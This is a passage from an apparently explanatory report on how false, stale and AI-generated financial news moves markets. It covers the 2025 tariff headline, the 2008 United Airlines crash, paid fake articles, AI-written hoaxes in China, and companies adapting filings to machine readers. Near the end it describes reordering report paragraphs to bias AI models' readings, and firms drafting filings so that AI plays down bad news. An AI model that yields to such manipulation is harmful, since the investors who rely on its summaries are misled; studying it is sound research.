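| 10:15 | An anchor on CNBC, a business television channel, reads the claim out. A colleague says they are trying to find its source. |
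| By 10:18 | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner. |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC. |
| 10:33 | A CNBC correspondent reports that the White House press secretary calls it "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it. |
| 12:28 | Reuters formally withdraws its alert. |

S&P 500 companies gained $2.4 trillion in market value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. The index opened 4.7 percent down, rose to 3.4 percent up and closed down 0.2 percent. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* describes an 8 percent swing in about half an hour. CNN notes that shares were already recovering from their early lows, so the headline did not cause all of the swing.

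The accounts disagree about some of the times. NBC News reports that CNBC first mentioned the claim at about 10:14, and accounts differ on whether the banner appeared within a minute of the anchor's words or up to three minutes later. Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*, writes that Walter Bloomberg posted "later in the day" than Hammer Capital, although the two posts were two minutes apart. Poynter quoted a description of shares surging 8 percent "in seconds", but the rise took about ten minutes.

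The disagreement over the headline's origin matters more, because prices began to climb before the earliest post that reporters could find. Hammer Capital first told NBC News that it had reacted to CNBC and Reuters, but the Reuters headline it pointed to came out nine minutes after its own post. It later said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account also remembered seeing it on X at 10:09. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline circulated afterwards, but the bank searched its email and found no sign that the note was authentic. It is still unclear whether the claim spread through private messages first, or whether shares were rising for some other reason and people then used the headline to explain the rise.

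People then took the rising price as evidence that the headline was true. The person behind Walter Bloomberg could not find the claim on any of the main newswires but judged it reliable "given the market movement (+4.5%)". CNBC's anchors came across it while trying to explain the rally. A CNBC employee then put it in the banner, mistakenly thinking colleagues had confirmed it, and Reuters relied on the banner. Benzinga, a small newswire, also ran it, and its version appeared on Bloomberg terminals two minutes later, according to The New World's *Was Trump’s market carnage the plan all along?*. By 10:20 a trader could have seen the claim from two X accounts, CNBC, Benzinga and Reuters. These are the five reports in the worked example, and there is no sign that any of them had its own source.

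The error began when somebody misread or exaggerated an interview, and journalists repeated the claim without waiting for the White House to respond. Software sped up the market's reaction, since many investors use programs that scan headlines for signals to buy or sell, according to NBC News. None of the accounts has data on who placed the orders, so the share of the buying those programs did is unknown. The false headline would have appeared on CNBC even if the market had reacted more slowly.

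The claim was on national television three or four minutes after the first post, but CNBC carried the denial only after 22 minutes. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation, said in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* that checking is slow partly because it is hard to trace where a claim started. In this case, though, nobody needed to know the origin to check the claim. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics, told Czopek that the missing step was getting a response from the White House before publication.

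Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China. The headline was still false that Monday, because Hassett had not said it, and Czopek found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause. But anyone who bought on the false report and held for two days owned shares when a similar announcement came. The fall after 10:33 shows that traders had stopped believing the report, not that a pause was unlikely.

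### United Airlines and the story from 2002

In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* correctly reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Nearly six years later, the same article caused the company's share price to fall by three-quarters in a few minutes.

The article resurfaced on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, somebody came across it late one night while looking up airline cancellation policies. A link then appeared in the site's list of popular business stories. Cohen (2008), in *Update on United Airlines story*, gives the log of Google's crawler, the program that looks for new pages. At 1:17 am New York time on Sunday 7 September 2008, the crawler found no such link in the list. At 1:36 it found one and followed it. The article had no date of its own, but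 the page printed that day's date above it, so Google News indexed the story as new.

CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) points out that the story then did no harm for about 33 hours. At 10:53 on Monday morning, a researcher at Income Securities Advisors who was searching for recent bankruptcies found the story and sent a summary to subscribers through Bloomberg terminals.

*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces the fall and partial recovery of the shares, which had closed at $12.30 on Friday and stood at $11.85 when the summary went out. They began to drop at about 10:57, reached $3 by 11:00, and had recovered to around $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2 percent. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in "Tribune,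 Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco". An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $3,000 for a holding worth about $11,250 when trading resumed.

Sources disagree about when United's denial appeared. CJR says Bloomberg News reported it at 11:06 and a minute later wrongly cited the *Tribune* as saying that the company had filed for bankruptcy. Carvalho and colleagues put the denial at 11:16. If the later time is right, the shares more than doubled from their low before any denial appeared, so some buyers had worked out that the story was wrong or thought the price had fallen too far.

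Anyone who read the article could have seen that it was old. It gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, and the readers' comments below it were from 2002. The Tribune company said that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it, Out-Law reported.

### What the United case showed about automated readers

One automated reader, Google's crawler, certainly misdated the story by using the date of the page. That rule was reasonable for most news sites. The story's text contained facts that would have shown the date was wrong, but the program didn't compare them with anything.

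It is much less certain that trading programs read the bankruptcy headline and sold. HotHardware's *Internet Bots*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the start of the sale to programs that trade on headlines. The financial modeller Emanuel Derman, in *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, doubted that anyone would let a machine trade on a story it had detected, though he accepted that programs sell shares in response to falling prices. The timing gives his doubts some support. A program that reacted to the 10:53 summary should have sold within seconds, yet the shares held up for about four minutes and then lost three-quarters of their value in three minutes. That looks more like people reading the summary first and software selling as the price fell. The timing isn't proof, since few programs may have been reading that firm's summaries. Carvalho and colleagues cite a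 study by Lei and Li that found that trades during the plunge were more frequent and spread over more exchanges, but no larger. Either hurried people or programs could have produced that pattern.

United's shares also stayed depressed after investors learned that the story was from 2002. Carvalho and colleagues estimated how the shares would have performed without the story, using a model that predicted United's returns from the overall market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. The shares traded an average of 19 percent below the prediction over the rest of that week and did not return to it until the seventh day.

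The researchers tested three explanations for the slow recovery. Trading in the shares might have become harder, but spreads were close to normal after the first day and volume was, if anything, high. Investors might have become wary of all news about United, but its price swings in the following days were no larger than the model predicted. United also had financial ties to JPMorgan Chase, the main clearing bank for Lehman Brothers, which failed the next Monday, but adding the health of US banks to the model barely changed the result. The slow recovery remains unexplained, and it is a single episode from one of the worst weeks for markets in decades.

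Shares of airlines that the story did not mention also fell. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways dropped 26 to 32 percent at the worst point and closed 2.5 to 5.3 percent down. At the lowest prices, these four airlines and United had together lost about $3.5 billion in value. Investors seem to have reasoned that whatever had bankrupted United would hurt the others.

### Old news that is still true

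United's bankruptcy was over by 2008, so the article described the company falsely. Most stale news, which repeats information that is already public, is still accurate. In May 1998 the *New York Times* put a cancer research discovery on its front page, and shares in EntreMed, the company behind it, rose 330 percent. *Nature* and the *Times* itself had both reported the discovery more than five months earlier. Carvalho and colleagues cite this case, which Huberman and Regev documented, to distinguish accurate stale news from false news. The discovery still mattered for EntreMed's future profits, and investors may have missed it the first time.

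A single case can't show whether investors regularly overreact to repeated news. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) measured how stale each story was by comparing its text with the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories, but the return on a day with stale news tended to reverse in the following week, so even the smaller reaction was partly an overreaction. Retail investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale, and the reversal was significantly larger in stocks where they traded more than average.

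AP's automated earnings stories seem to fit this description, because they repeated public facts and drew in small investors, yet Blankespoor and colleagues saw no sign that they distorted prices. One likely reason is the choice of companies, since Tetlock's measure works best for companies the press covers often, whereas an AP story was frequently the only article about a small company's results.

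Fedyk and Hodson looked for the same effect in more than 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals between 2000 and 2014. In nearly half of the articles, at least 80 percent of the distinct words had appeared in similar recent stories about the company. The researchers separated reprints, which mostly follow one earlier article, from recombinations, which draw on several. When 10 percent of a company's news consisted of recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved 0.13 percentage points more on the next trading day, in either direction. These larger moves were more likely to reverse within a week. Over the years, investors reacted less and less to old news in general, but the gap between their reactions to recombinations and to reprints grew.

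The pattern also appears in news about the whole economy, where readers can find the original figures for free. *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market* (Birz, 2012) found that newspaper stories about already public unemployment figures were related to the S&P 500's return over the next week, and that the effect then reversed completely.

These data predate language models, but an AI summary of several articles is also a recombination, because it contains nothing new and doesn't look like any one of its sources. If Fedyk and Hodson are right about what confuses professionals, such a summary should be harder to recognize as old news than a plain reprint.

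### Mistakes that machines made

People were involved at the decisive moment in both the misread interview and the *Sun-Sentinel*'s popular list. The best-known error by news-writing software itself is AP's Netflix story of July 2015, which reported a 71 percent fall in the share price because it did not account for a 7-for-1 split. The split turned each old share into seven new ones, each worth about a seventh as much. Seven new shares at 29 percent of the old price were worth 7 × 0.29 = 2.03 times one old share, so the story reported a heavy loss when shareholders' money had roughly doubled.

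There is no record of a price move after the Netflix story. A move would have been surprising, because the error was about the past share price, which anyone about to trade could see on a chart.

Errors in AI summaries are more common but usually smaller. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Bloomberg had already corrected at least three dozen of that year's AI summaries. One of them gave the wrong timing for a tariff decision, although the article underneath had it right. News about tariff timing can move markets, as it did on 7 April, but nobody appears to have linked any of the corrected summaries to a change in prices.

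The press's recent cases are mostly outside finance. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a *New York Times* article that attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre. He had never said the words, which were an AI-generated summary of his views. The error resembles the way Hassett's non-answer turned into a statement, except that here software supplied the wording. Again, there is no record of an effect on any market.

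*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example closer to financial news. It tested chatbots with multiple-choice questions about the news, including one on US tariff revenue in 2025. The chatbot found several figures, including $240 billion a year, $264 billion and $287 billion, but wrongly chose $320 billion, saying that two reports supported it. It had mistaken matching numbers for confirmation, since one report gave total customs *and* excise duties up to November and the other gave an annualised rate, which is what a year would bring in if the current pace continued. Its four citations were redirect links through Google's search service instead of the original pages' addresses, which made the mistake harder to trace.

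Hardly anybody has looked for price moves caused by these errors, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the errors are harmless. A wrong summary about a small company might move its shares by 1 percent for ten minutes without any reporter noticing. Von Beschwitz and colleagues could measure such effects for news analytics only because RavenPack gave them a record of its old mistakes. A publisher's log of corrected summaries, with the time of each error and correction, would allow a similar test.

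### Catching each kind of machine error

A template produces few errors, but it repeats each one whenever the same conditions arise. If a feed misses share splits and 8 of 4,000 companies split their shares that quarter, 8 stories will contain the same error. An editor who spots one can find the rest by checking the other companies that split their shares, and adding one rule to the template prevents the error from recurring.

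A language model's errors vary. Suppose it writes 4,000 summaries and makes one error in each of 40. One summary misstates a year, another supplies a cause that the company never gave, and a third reports a forecast as a result. An editor who reads 100 summaries at random will find one of these errors on average. The other 39 stay in circulation, and the one the editor found gives little idea of what they look like. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the model errs, but it removes few of the errors.

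| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | Wrong or missing data | Wording that the source doesn't support |
| How errors resemble one another | Identical for every company affected | Each one different |
| How they look to a reader | Often absurd, like a 71 percent fall | Usually plausible |
| After somebody finds one | A single rule prevents the rest | The others remain |

Template errors are often absurd, so crude checks work well on them. A program can hold back any story in which a share price has moved by more than half since January until a person has looked at it. This check would have stopped the Netflix story, but it would also delay some true ones. A better check compares the change in share price with the change in market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company's share price has fallen by 71 percent while its market value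 has doubled, its number of shares must have increased.

Plausible errors pass such tests. A summary that gives revenue growth of 8 percent instead of 6 looks normal, and only a comparison with the source reveals the mistake. Software can search the source for every figure in a summary and for the exact words of every quotation. A search of Poilievre's speeches and interviews would not have found the quotation, and the recording of Hassett's interview didn't contain the statement in the headline. Matching numbers is less reliable. The chatbot's $320 billion would have passed because two of its sources contained that figure, so the check also has to compare what each number measures and over what period.

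An old story can match its source perfectly, so it is more useful to check whether the facts in it agree with today's data. The United story, for example, gave a share price of 97 cents, which did not match the current price. Rumours can be checked by tracing each report back and counting the separate origins instead of the copies. This is easy when outlets link to their sources and sometimes impossible when they don't. The original writer of the April 2025 headline is still unknown.

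A second language model can do some of this checking, but it is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the first. Ross and colleagues' seven models made overlapping trading decisions. If models also tend to misread the same text, a checker will miss more errors than its average accuracy suggests.

More reliable machines may not reduce the damage from each remaining error, because a news source that is nearly always right gets fast and heavy trading on everything it publishes, including its mistakes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that trading programs relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had been accurate before. Where past accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the software's effect on prices in the first five seconds was almost twice as large.

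## False news made to move prices

Manipulating a market with false information means making a false or misleading statement to affect trading, when the statement does affect trading or is likely to. Suppose a man buys 10,000 shares in a snack maker at $10, invents a takeover bid, and sells at $11 to people who believe it, making $10,000. When the company denies the story, the price returns to $10 and the buyers have lost $10,000.

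The errors in the previous section lacked this intent. Some other practices also look like manipulation:

| | Is the statement false? | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes, or misleading | A change in the price |
| Rumour | The person repeating it often doesn't know | Often only to pass on news |
| Undisclosed paid promotion | Not necessarily | A fee from the company |
| False story written for advertising income | Yes | Clicks |

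The categories overlap. A paid promoter who invents a contract is also a manipulator, and a story written for clicks can move a price as much as one written for a trading profit.

In one click-seeking case, a woman in Sichuan, China, posted an article of about 3,000 characters on 20 May 2026 that a language model had written. It made up changes to stamp duty on shares and to the rule that stops investors selling shares on the day they buy them, according to 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Police concluded that she wanted income from web traffic, and they penalised her anyway.

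### A hacked news account and a generated image

At 1:07 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1 percent in roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. A group supporting the Syrian government claimed responsibility. Its aims were political and nobody has shown that it traded, so the episode may not have been manipulation in the sense above.

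On 22 May 2023 a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. One of the accounts that posted it had a paid verification badge and a name suggesting a link to Bloomberg. The Dow fell about 80 points, or a quarter of a percent, between 10:06 and 10:10 am, and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department did not deny the explosion until 10:27, so traders had already worked out that the picture was false, or had at least stopped worrying about it.

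The human-written sentence from 2013 moved the market about four times as far as the generated image, most likely because the sentence came from AP's real account and the image didn't. Two events are too few to establish a trend.

### What paid fake articles did to prices

The best evidence on fake news made for money comes from a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation into secretly paid articles on investor websites. In April 2017 the SEC, the US markets regulator, announced civil fraud charges against 27 companies and individuals. More than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the company had not paid the writer, according to Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News*.

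*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) studied 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. The sample is unusually reliable because an industry whistleblower had gone undercover to identify the fakes. Over the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume was more than 50 percent higher than after genuine articles published on the same platform at the same time, and company-specific volatility was about 40 percent higher. The volume effect came mainly from the smallest tenth of listed companies and was larger where small investors owned more of the shares.

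Share prices of the smallest companies rose by an average of 8 percent in the six months after a fake article appeared. They then lost the whole gain over the course of a year and ended 2.5 percent below where they started. Large companies' share prices showed no effect.

The 8 percent estimate is better read as the effect of a whole promotion than of the paid articles alone. Companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the articles, which suggests a coordinated campaign, and there were signs that insiders had positioned themselves to benefit.

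*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* used the same SEC crackdown but found a weaker market reaction. Fake articles on Seeking Alpha attracted more attention than genuine ones, but trading volume rose less and prices reacted less, as if investors had discounted them. The two studies' results on volume differ, probably in large part because they compared the fakes with different genuine articles. There is therefore some evidence that fake articles inflate the share prices of very small companies, but little that they fool the market generally.

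Kogan and colleagues also found that after the public learned of the fakes, trading in response to all articles on these platforms, including genuine ones, fell by 5.2 percent. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), reports a fall of 23.5 percent for small companies. Reactions to the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and companies' own filings did not change. Readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but those words did not predict which articles were fake. Readers had become more suspicious but no better at identifying fakes, which also hurt honest writers on the same sites.

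### Whether AI makes manipulation worse

In March 2025 Chinese state newspapers warned that AI had become a new tool for misleading investors, according to Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news*. The full argument needs four premises:

1. AI makes false stories cheaper to produce.
2. People and software find them harder to recognise.
3. Trading programs act on them before anybody has checked.
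4. The person behind the story makes a profit that is worth the risk.

AI has clearly made false stories easier to produce. The best-documented case concerns soda ash, a glassmaking chemical whose price people in China can bet on through futures contracts. The *China Securities Journal* report *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026) gives the details from the Sichuan securities regulator's decision. On 28 November 2023 a retail investor surnamed Sun posted four AI-written articles claiming that a boiler failure had stopped production at a listed soda-ash company for at least six months. Two days later he posted 13 more, saying that an earthquake had damaged its plant. Those 13 took 42 minutes. He made 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) trading soda-ash futures during the period.

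False news was already easy to write without AI, though. 王's *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (2026), a report in the *National Business Daily*, describes another soda-ash hoax from 2023 that needed no AI. An investor took a real news story about the regulation of iron ore and replaced the keyword with "soda ash". Attracting readers is harder, and producing more text seems to have done little to help Sun do so. Sun's 17 articles had 8,794 views in total by the day after each batch appeared, and two of the articles accounted for 45 percent of those views.

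People were already bad at spotting fake financial news before AI could write it, so AI can't make them much worse. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* found no evidence that commenters could detect the paid articles, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only modest success. Machine learning did better in the same study, identifying the fakes from their language. A language-based tool built by Kogan and colleagues made few mistakes on the articles it classified, but it could not confidently classify most of them. Both tools learned from articles that people wrote before 2018, so a model that imitates an honest analyst's style might defeat them. The claim that AI makes fakes harder to spot is therefore more plausible for software than for human readers.

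Readers can judge a suspect article by its facts as well as its style. A study of 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha found that fakes appear more often in the days before quarterly results, when uncertainty about a company is greatest, and lose their effect once the results are out (summarised in University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). If so, automated earnings stories may help by bringing real figures to the small investors whom fakes mislead most.

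Trading programs react to false news before people can check it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Wealth Professional, the false tariff headline of April 2025 set off high-frequency trading. But large, closely watched markets also recover quickly, as they did after the AP tweet and RavenPack's mislabelled articles. The paid articles took effect over months, in shares that few professionals follow, where speed hardly mattered. Fast programs therefore make the effect of false news sharper in the markets where it is shortest.

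Sun had to hand over his 85,000 yuan profit and pay a fine of 400,000. With those penalties, the scheme would break even on average if regulators caught 85 ÷ (85 + 400), or 17.5 percent, of the people who tried it. Nobody knows what share they actually catch. The fines were much larger relative to profit for two people who spread a false story in August 2025 about chip orders at a listed company. They made 119.83 and 173.70 yuan, and the Beijing regulator fined them 200,000 and 250,000, 王 reports. With fines that large, the scheme loses money on average even if regulators catch only one offender in a thousand.

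These sums come only from people whom regulators caught, and successful manipulators may well be richer and more careful. Even so, there is no documented case of an AI-written article causing a large and lasting change in a share price. The regulator's published reasons in Sun's case cite damage to the normal flow of market information but no measured price move. The lower cost of producing fakes makes it reasonable to expect more of them, but the argument that each one will do more harm is much weaker.

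Companies can also mislead the market in their own name. In March 2026 a Chinese regulator fined Shuangliang Eco-Energy Systems 13 million yuan, more than 30 times Sun's fine, for misleading statements that exploited investors' enthusiasm for commercial spaceflight (Shi, 2026, *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors*).

### Two studies from 2026

In *The ripple effect*, Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov (2026) used machine learning to collect a large set of fake stories from public sources. They scored the stories' sentiment with a language model tuned for finance and tested whether the number of stories was related to short-term share returns. Negative fake stories had a significant effect, which was stronger for shares that are hard to trade and in uncertain times.

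Arcuri, Gandolfi and Russo (2023), in *Does fake news impact stock returns?*, studied American and European fake news stories from 2007 to 2019 and found that negative ones briefly lowered returns while positive ones had no clear effect. In a well-known case, shares in Farmland Partners, a US owner of farmland, fell by about 40 percent in July 2018 after a pseudonymous author who stood to gain from a fall attacked the company in an article on Seeking Alpha. Three years later, the author conceded in a settlement that the article contained false allegations. Moss, in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, uses the case as an example of fake news.

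The main weakness of Fedorova and colleagues' design is that falling prices may cause fake news, rather than the other way round. Companies whose shares are already falling attract unpleasant rumours, as do markets in a panic, which is when the study finds the strongest effects. Their fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between companies but can't rule out this reverse causation. The estimate would also include the price effects of any genuine stories that the software misclassified as fake.

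Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asks a different question, which is whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about misinformation. The method has several steps:

1. Collect the 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mention both AI and risk.
2. Let software group them into themes, and match the themes to categories in a public catalogue of AI risks. Four categories, including misinformation, received any coverage.
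3. Measure each day's coverage in each category and keep only the unexpected part.
4. Estimate how much each share's return moves with those surprises over three months. This is the share's exposure.
5. Each month, buy the fifth of shares with the highest exposure, sell short the fifth with the lowest, and record the result a month later.

For misinformation, this portfolio earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than standard risk models predict, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year. The other three categories showed no reliable excess return.

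The result is somewhat fragile. Before adjustment for standard risks, the gain was 0.43 percent a month and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The three adjusted estimates that Shen reports in most detail have t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 1.94 to 2.23. Because Shen tested four categories, a cautious threshold would be about 2.5. Shen also ran 30 versions of a second method, and all gave significant results for misinformation, but they used the same shares and news.

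The gap in exposure between the top and bottom fifths also shrank quickly. It was 0.0915 when Shen formed the portfolios and 0.0044, about a twentieth as large, in the following month, when the portfolios earned their returns. It is hard to see why investors would demand much extra return for a risk that had nearly disappeared by the time they bore it.

The largest problem is that the measure labeled "misinformation" depends on a single theme about elections, regulation and online platforms. It peaks at events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. The pattern also appears in the years before ChatGPT. The results are therefore not evidence that investors demand compensation for the risk of false news, let alone AI-written false news.

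### What the law forbids, and who answers for a program

| | Main rule | What the authorities must show about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| United States | SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with trading securities | Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
| European Union | The Market Abuse Regulation forbids spreading information, including rumours, that gives false signals about a security | The speaker knew, or ought to have known, that it was false |
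| China | Article 56 of the Securities Law and Article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law forbid inventing or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the market | In Sun's case, publishing unverified claims was enough to establish intent |

None of the three requires the speaker to have made money. In China, somebody with little or no illegal gain faces a fine of 200,000 to 2 million yuan, according to *滥用AI编造股市谣言，四川南充一女子被行政处罚* (2026), a report on the technology site ITHome (IT之家). Separately, a section of the US Securities Act of 1933 makes it illegal to promote a share for a fee without disclosing the fee, even if every word is true.

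Regulators can't fine a program, so they have to decide which person or company is responsible for what it writes. Responsibility is clear when someone uses AI to write fake news. Chinese lawyers say that "the AI generated it" is neither a defence nor a ground for a lighter penalty, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), an article on the finance site JRJ. Sun argued that he was not at fault, that his profits had nothing to do with the articles and that he had a mental illness. The regulator rejected all three arguments and counted all his profits from soda-ash futures during the period as illegal gain, without tracing them to particular articles.

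Liability is harder to determine when a news service's software repeats someone else's fake story in good faith, and it differs by jurisdiction. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, and in 2019 that someone who knowingly spreads another person's lie in order to defraud can also be liable. A publisher that was merely careless would probably not be liable under either ruling. According to Advisor Perspectives (2018), the SEC's 2017 promotion cases led to settlements from $2,200 to $4.8 million. The SEC charged authors, their employers and some of the companies that had paid for promotion, but none of the websites.

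The EU's "ought to have known" standard is stricter. In November 2016, Bloomberg published alerts based on a hoax press release about Vinci, a French construction company, whose shares fell about 18 percent within minutes. The French markets regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 for not checking the release, and an appeals court later reduced the fine to €3 million. Journalists handled that release, but if a model had suggested the alerts and an editor had approved them in seconds, the regulator would presumably still have asked what checks Bloomberg had made.

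A fund whose trading program buys because of a fake news story has made no false statement, so it is normally a victim. It may still have broken other rules. EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, and US brokers with direct access to exchanges must have risk controls on the orders they pass on.

### Labels on AI text

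China has the broadest labelling duty. Since September 2025, AI services must put visible labels on the text they generate and hidden markers in the files, and platforms must look for unlabelled material. TechNode (2026) reported in February 2026 that the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in an enforcement campaign. The campaign covered all subjects, and the violations included impersonation and invented incidents as well as missing labels.

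Under the timetable set in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest from August 2026. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Most of the news agencies' AI summaries would therefore need no label if people review them as the agencies say. The United States has no general federal requirement to label AI text, and California's AI transparency law covers images, video and audio but not writing.

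Labels help readers understand how an honest publisher works. They do less against manipulation, because a person willing to invent an earthquake would also leave off the label. Labels show whether a person or a machine wrote a text, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. China's rules require a label on an accurate AI summary of a soda-ash company's results, but would not require one on the altered iron-ore story if a person had made it by hand, which could be done in a few minutes.

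## When AI systems write and read the same news

Suppose a language model summarises a snack maker's results and calls them weak. Other programs read the summary and sell the shares, so the price falls. The next day the model writes about the fall and gives its own earlier summary as the reason. This is a feedback loop, in which a program's output changes what it or a similar program reads later.

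Financial news has at least three such loops. Companies may write differently because software will read their reports. Chatbots may recommend the companies that the press covers most, which could bring those companies still more buyers and coverage. Machine-written text may also become the source material or training data for more machine-written text. (Shimao's trading programs, which retrain on prices that their own trades have altered, form a similar loop without any text.)

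### Companies that write for software

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, used download logs from EDGAR, the database of US company filings, to test whether companies write their reports differently when they expect software to read them. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a web crawler or from an internet address that fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. By this count, machines made 39 percent of downloads in 2003 and 78 percent in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). These figures are upper limits for machine reading, since a program can download a report that nobody analyses.

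The researchers also scored how easily a program could process each report, including how easily it could separate tables from text. Companies whose expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher had scores 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by people were not linked to the scores. Shares traded sooner after reports with many machine downloads were released, especially if the reports were easy to process, so at least some of the machine downloads were probably for trading.

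Tidier tables do no harm, but changes in wording are more worrying because programs often judge a report's tone by counting words from a list. Researchers had long used a general list of negative words from Harvard. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for finance, which leaves out words such as "liability" that are routine in accounts, and trading firms adopted it. After 2011, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the new list, but their use of the Harvard words did not fall. Better business conditions should have reduced both, so the companies were probably editing for the software.

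When a company's share of machine downloads was one standard deviation higher, the new list's negative words made up 0.1 percentage points less of its report, or 30 words in a report of 30,000. If the report would otherwise have had 450 negative words (an invented figure), a program would score it as about 7 percent less negative. The program would then rank this company above an equally troubled one that had not edited its report.

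The published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), adds a second test based on BERT, a 2018 language model that processes words in context. It also supports the idea that companies were adapting to software. According to the abstract on Cao's university page, the link was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and at those with less risk of being sued over their wording. Managers also adjusted their voices. In about 43,000 recordings of earnings calls, emotion-detection software rated managers with more machine listeners as more positive and, to a lesser degree, more excited.

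These results reflect a general weakness of programs that learn from past reports. Companies weren't reacting to the program when they wrote those reports, so the link it learned between words and profits weakens once companies know about it.

Modern language models recognise synonyms, but the order of paragraphs can affect their answers. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes an exercise that Bradford Levy sets his students at the University of Chicago. They try to get a more favourable answer from an AI model by rearranging the paragraphs of an annual report without rewriting them. Moving bad news to the middle can help, because some models give less weight to text there. Other students then try to undo the bias. The article also reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings in ways that make AI more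 likely to miss or play down unwelcome items.

Machine readers can also improve reports, because software that flags vague or evasive wording gives managers a reason to be clear. According to the Center On Executive Compensation's *AI Writes the Disclosure, Reads the Disclosure, then Votes on the Disclosure*, Keren Bar-Hava of Hebrew University calls this kind of incentive "AI-induced disclosure pressure". Much of the advice lawyers give is harmless. Romanek's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* recommends clean tables and consistent data tags, and tells companies to keep their call transcripts "human and honest".

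### When a model drafts the report

Companies now use language models to write as well. Blankespoor, deHaan and Li ran a commercial detector on earnings releases, prepared remarks for calls, and several kinds of regulatory filing, and found AI text in all of them by 2024. The highest rates, 2.5 to 4.5 percent, were in filings for new share issues, as Hirshleifer and colleagues note. These rates have probably risen since. In a 2025 survey by the US investor relations institute, nearly 60 percent of practitioners used AI at work, according to CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*.

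Researchers disagree about how this affects investors. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study its author worked on, which analyzed more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US annual reports. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive and less specific to the company. After their release, trading volume was lower, and price reactions in the first minutes were smaller and slower. Small investors traded more, and the study found no clear harm to overall price efficiency.

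*More Than Human* reports nearly the opposite for earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. More AI-generated language was associated with stronger market reactions, narrower bid-ask spreads and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The benefits were larger when the chief executive's own style was unclear, and managers with more reason to mislead investors used AI less.

Both results may be right. Clearer sentences help people follow a confusing chief executive, but a list of risks is useful mainly for details that apply to no other company, and smoothing the text can easily remove them. The Esade study's measure of AI-generated text is also imprecise. The number of sentences flagged as AI-generated rose by 38 percent after ChatGPT's launch, but hardly any company used a language model to write its filings before then, so the software must have been flagging many human sentences. If the amount of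 text stayed the same, only 38 of every 138 sentences flagged after the launch, or 28 percent, are above the earlier rate. Some of the weaker market reaction may therefore be due to stock phrases, whether people or software wrote them.

### Attention that feeds on itself

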